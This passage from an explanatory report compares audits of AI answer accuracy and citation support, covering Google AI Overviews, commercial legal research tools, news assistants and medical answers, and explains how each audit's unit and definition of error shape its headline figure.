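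Unreadable pages can't explain the gap, because they make it look smaller. They make the trending searches look worse than they were and the health audit look better, since a health statement with an unreadable page counts only if another page supports it. HallOumi's pass rate would fall from 47.1% to 39% if all 2,618 undecided statements were unsupported, and rise to 56% if all were supported.

The evidence doesn't show how many points each difference accounts for, but the unit and the choice of pages probably matter more than the subject of the questions. Running both methods on the same saved overviews would settle it.

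### The New York Times and Oumi

For the New York Times, Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. According to an article in the Miami Herald, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The article also reports that the share of correct answers that were not fully supported rose from 37% to 56% over the same period.

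In one case, an overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was imprecise, and Wikipedia gave both years.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains the method. GPT-5 compared each overview with the accepted answer, so additional false statements didn't make an overview incorrect. HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to HallOumi, judged whether the cited sources supported each claim. It read only the fragments of text that Google's links point to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could fail. Oumi left out overviews for which it couldn't find all the fragments. That left 1,609 from the February round:

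- 39% were correct and fully supported.
- 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim.
- 9% were incorrect.

Of the 4,876 claims in these overviews, 67% were supported. In a very small test, a person checked HallOumi's verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Agnoli and colleagues compare the 67% with their own 47.1% as if both came from the same classifier, but the classifier versions differ.

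The rise in unsupported answers is based on less data than the article suggests. According to Webb, the 37% and 56% figures come from 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds, and they are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is still more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it on these questions.

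The comparison also depends on whether support is measured per overview or per claim. About 57% of Oumi's correct overviews had an unsupported claim, almost the same as the 58% of all overviews in the trending searches. But Oumi's rate per claim was three times as high, because its overviews had about three claims each, compared with 13 in the trending searches.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a spokesperson also criticised the use of one AI to grade another. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on the corrected version that Google prefers. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about real searches. For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept only questions that had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to hallucinate, so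 ordinary searches are probably easier.

The objection matters most for the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, assuming every search produces an overview. If only 13.7% do, as with the trending queries, the figure falls to 7 million. Both estimates also apply an error rate from unusually hard questions to ordinary ones.

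### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools once advertised them as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 questions about US law. They publicly registered the questions before testing, so they couldn't afterward pick the ones the tools got wrong.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A fourth evaluator, who hadn't seen the first labels, regraded 48 answers and agreed with those labels on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, as did refusals.

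| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of answers from Lexis+ AI contained hallucinations, compared with 44% from Westlaw and 46% from Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

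The graders required valid legal authority, a stricter test than matching the text. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the court struck that law down. An automatic checker might pass the answer because the case does discuss the law.

The companies disputed the results. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, first objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it wasn't meant to do, as Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports. The company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out. When that tool did worse, Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, cited internal tests with about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI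 Study* (2024). Those tests reflected how customers use the product, so easier questions may explain part of the difference. Dahn also encouraged customers to compare the products themselves.

LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* emphasises the company's lead over its competitor and explains that the company promises real linked citations, not perfect answers. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

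All these figures date from spring 2024, and later tests haven't replaced them. In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 US legal questions. The four products scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than a comparison group of lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But the test did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes.

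Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems built for research, not commercial products. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. Some figures are hard to interpret. For the best system on civil law, 8.3% of answers had a claim that was contradicted or not mentioned, but 16.6% had a contradicted claim. The second figure can't be larger than the first if both use the same labels.

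Errors still reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors.

### News and medical references

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

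An accurate answer could fail because it lacked context or a proper source, so the 45% figure is not a rate of false answers. The graders worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants use, and they may have known which assistant wrote each answer. Regrading some answers blind would make the comparison between assistants more convincing.

SourceCheckup, a method that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether the sources cited in language models' medical answers support those answers. A language model splits each answer into statements and checks them against the cited pages. Doctors reviewed a sample of its decisions and agreed with about 88%. The study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with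 web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

Xu and colleagues cite the range of 50% to 90% as a share of statements, but it is a share of answers. Comparing it with their own figure of 11% of claims makes Google look far better than it should. The comparable figure for the trending searches is 58%, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim.

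In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link, and the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The test did not measure how often the tools misreport an article they have found. OpenAI called an earlier Tow Center test of ChatGPT atypical of how people use the product. That is a fair objection to treating such results as a general error rate, but publishers who want credit for their work would still care about them.

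### What each audit counted as an error

| Audit | Unit | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Claim | No cited page mentions it, a cited page contradicts it, or the cited pages conflict | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited paragraph or bullet | The attached pages don't support it | 43.3% after correction |
| Webb (Oumi), support | Claim | The linked text fragments don't support it | 33% |
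| Webb (Oumi), correctness | Answer | It doesn't match the accepted answer | 9% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Answer | It contains a false statement or a source that doesn't support it | 17% to 33% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Answer | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, context or opinion | 45% |
| SourceCheckup | Answer | The cited pages don't support every statement | 50% to 90% |
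| Tow Center | Query | The tool doesn't correctly identify the article | Over 60% |
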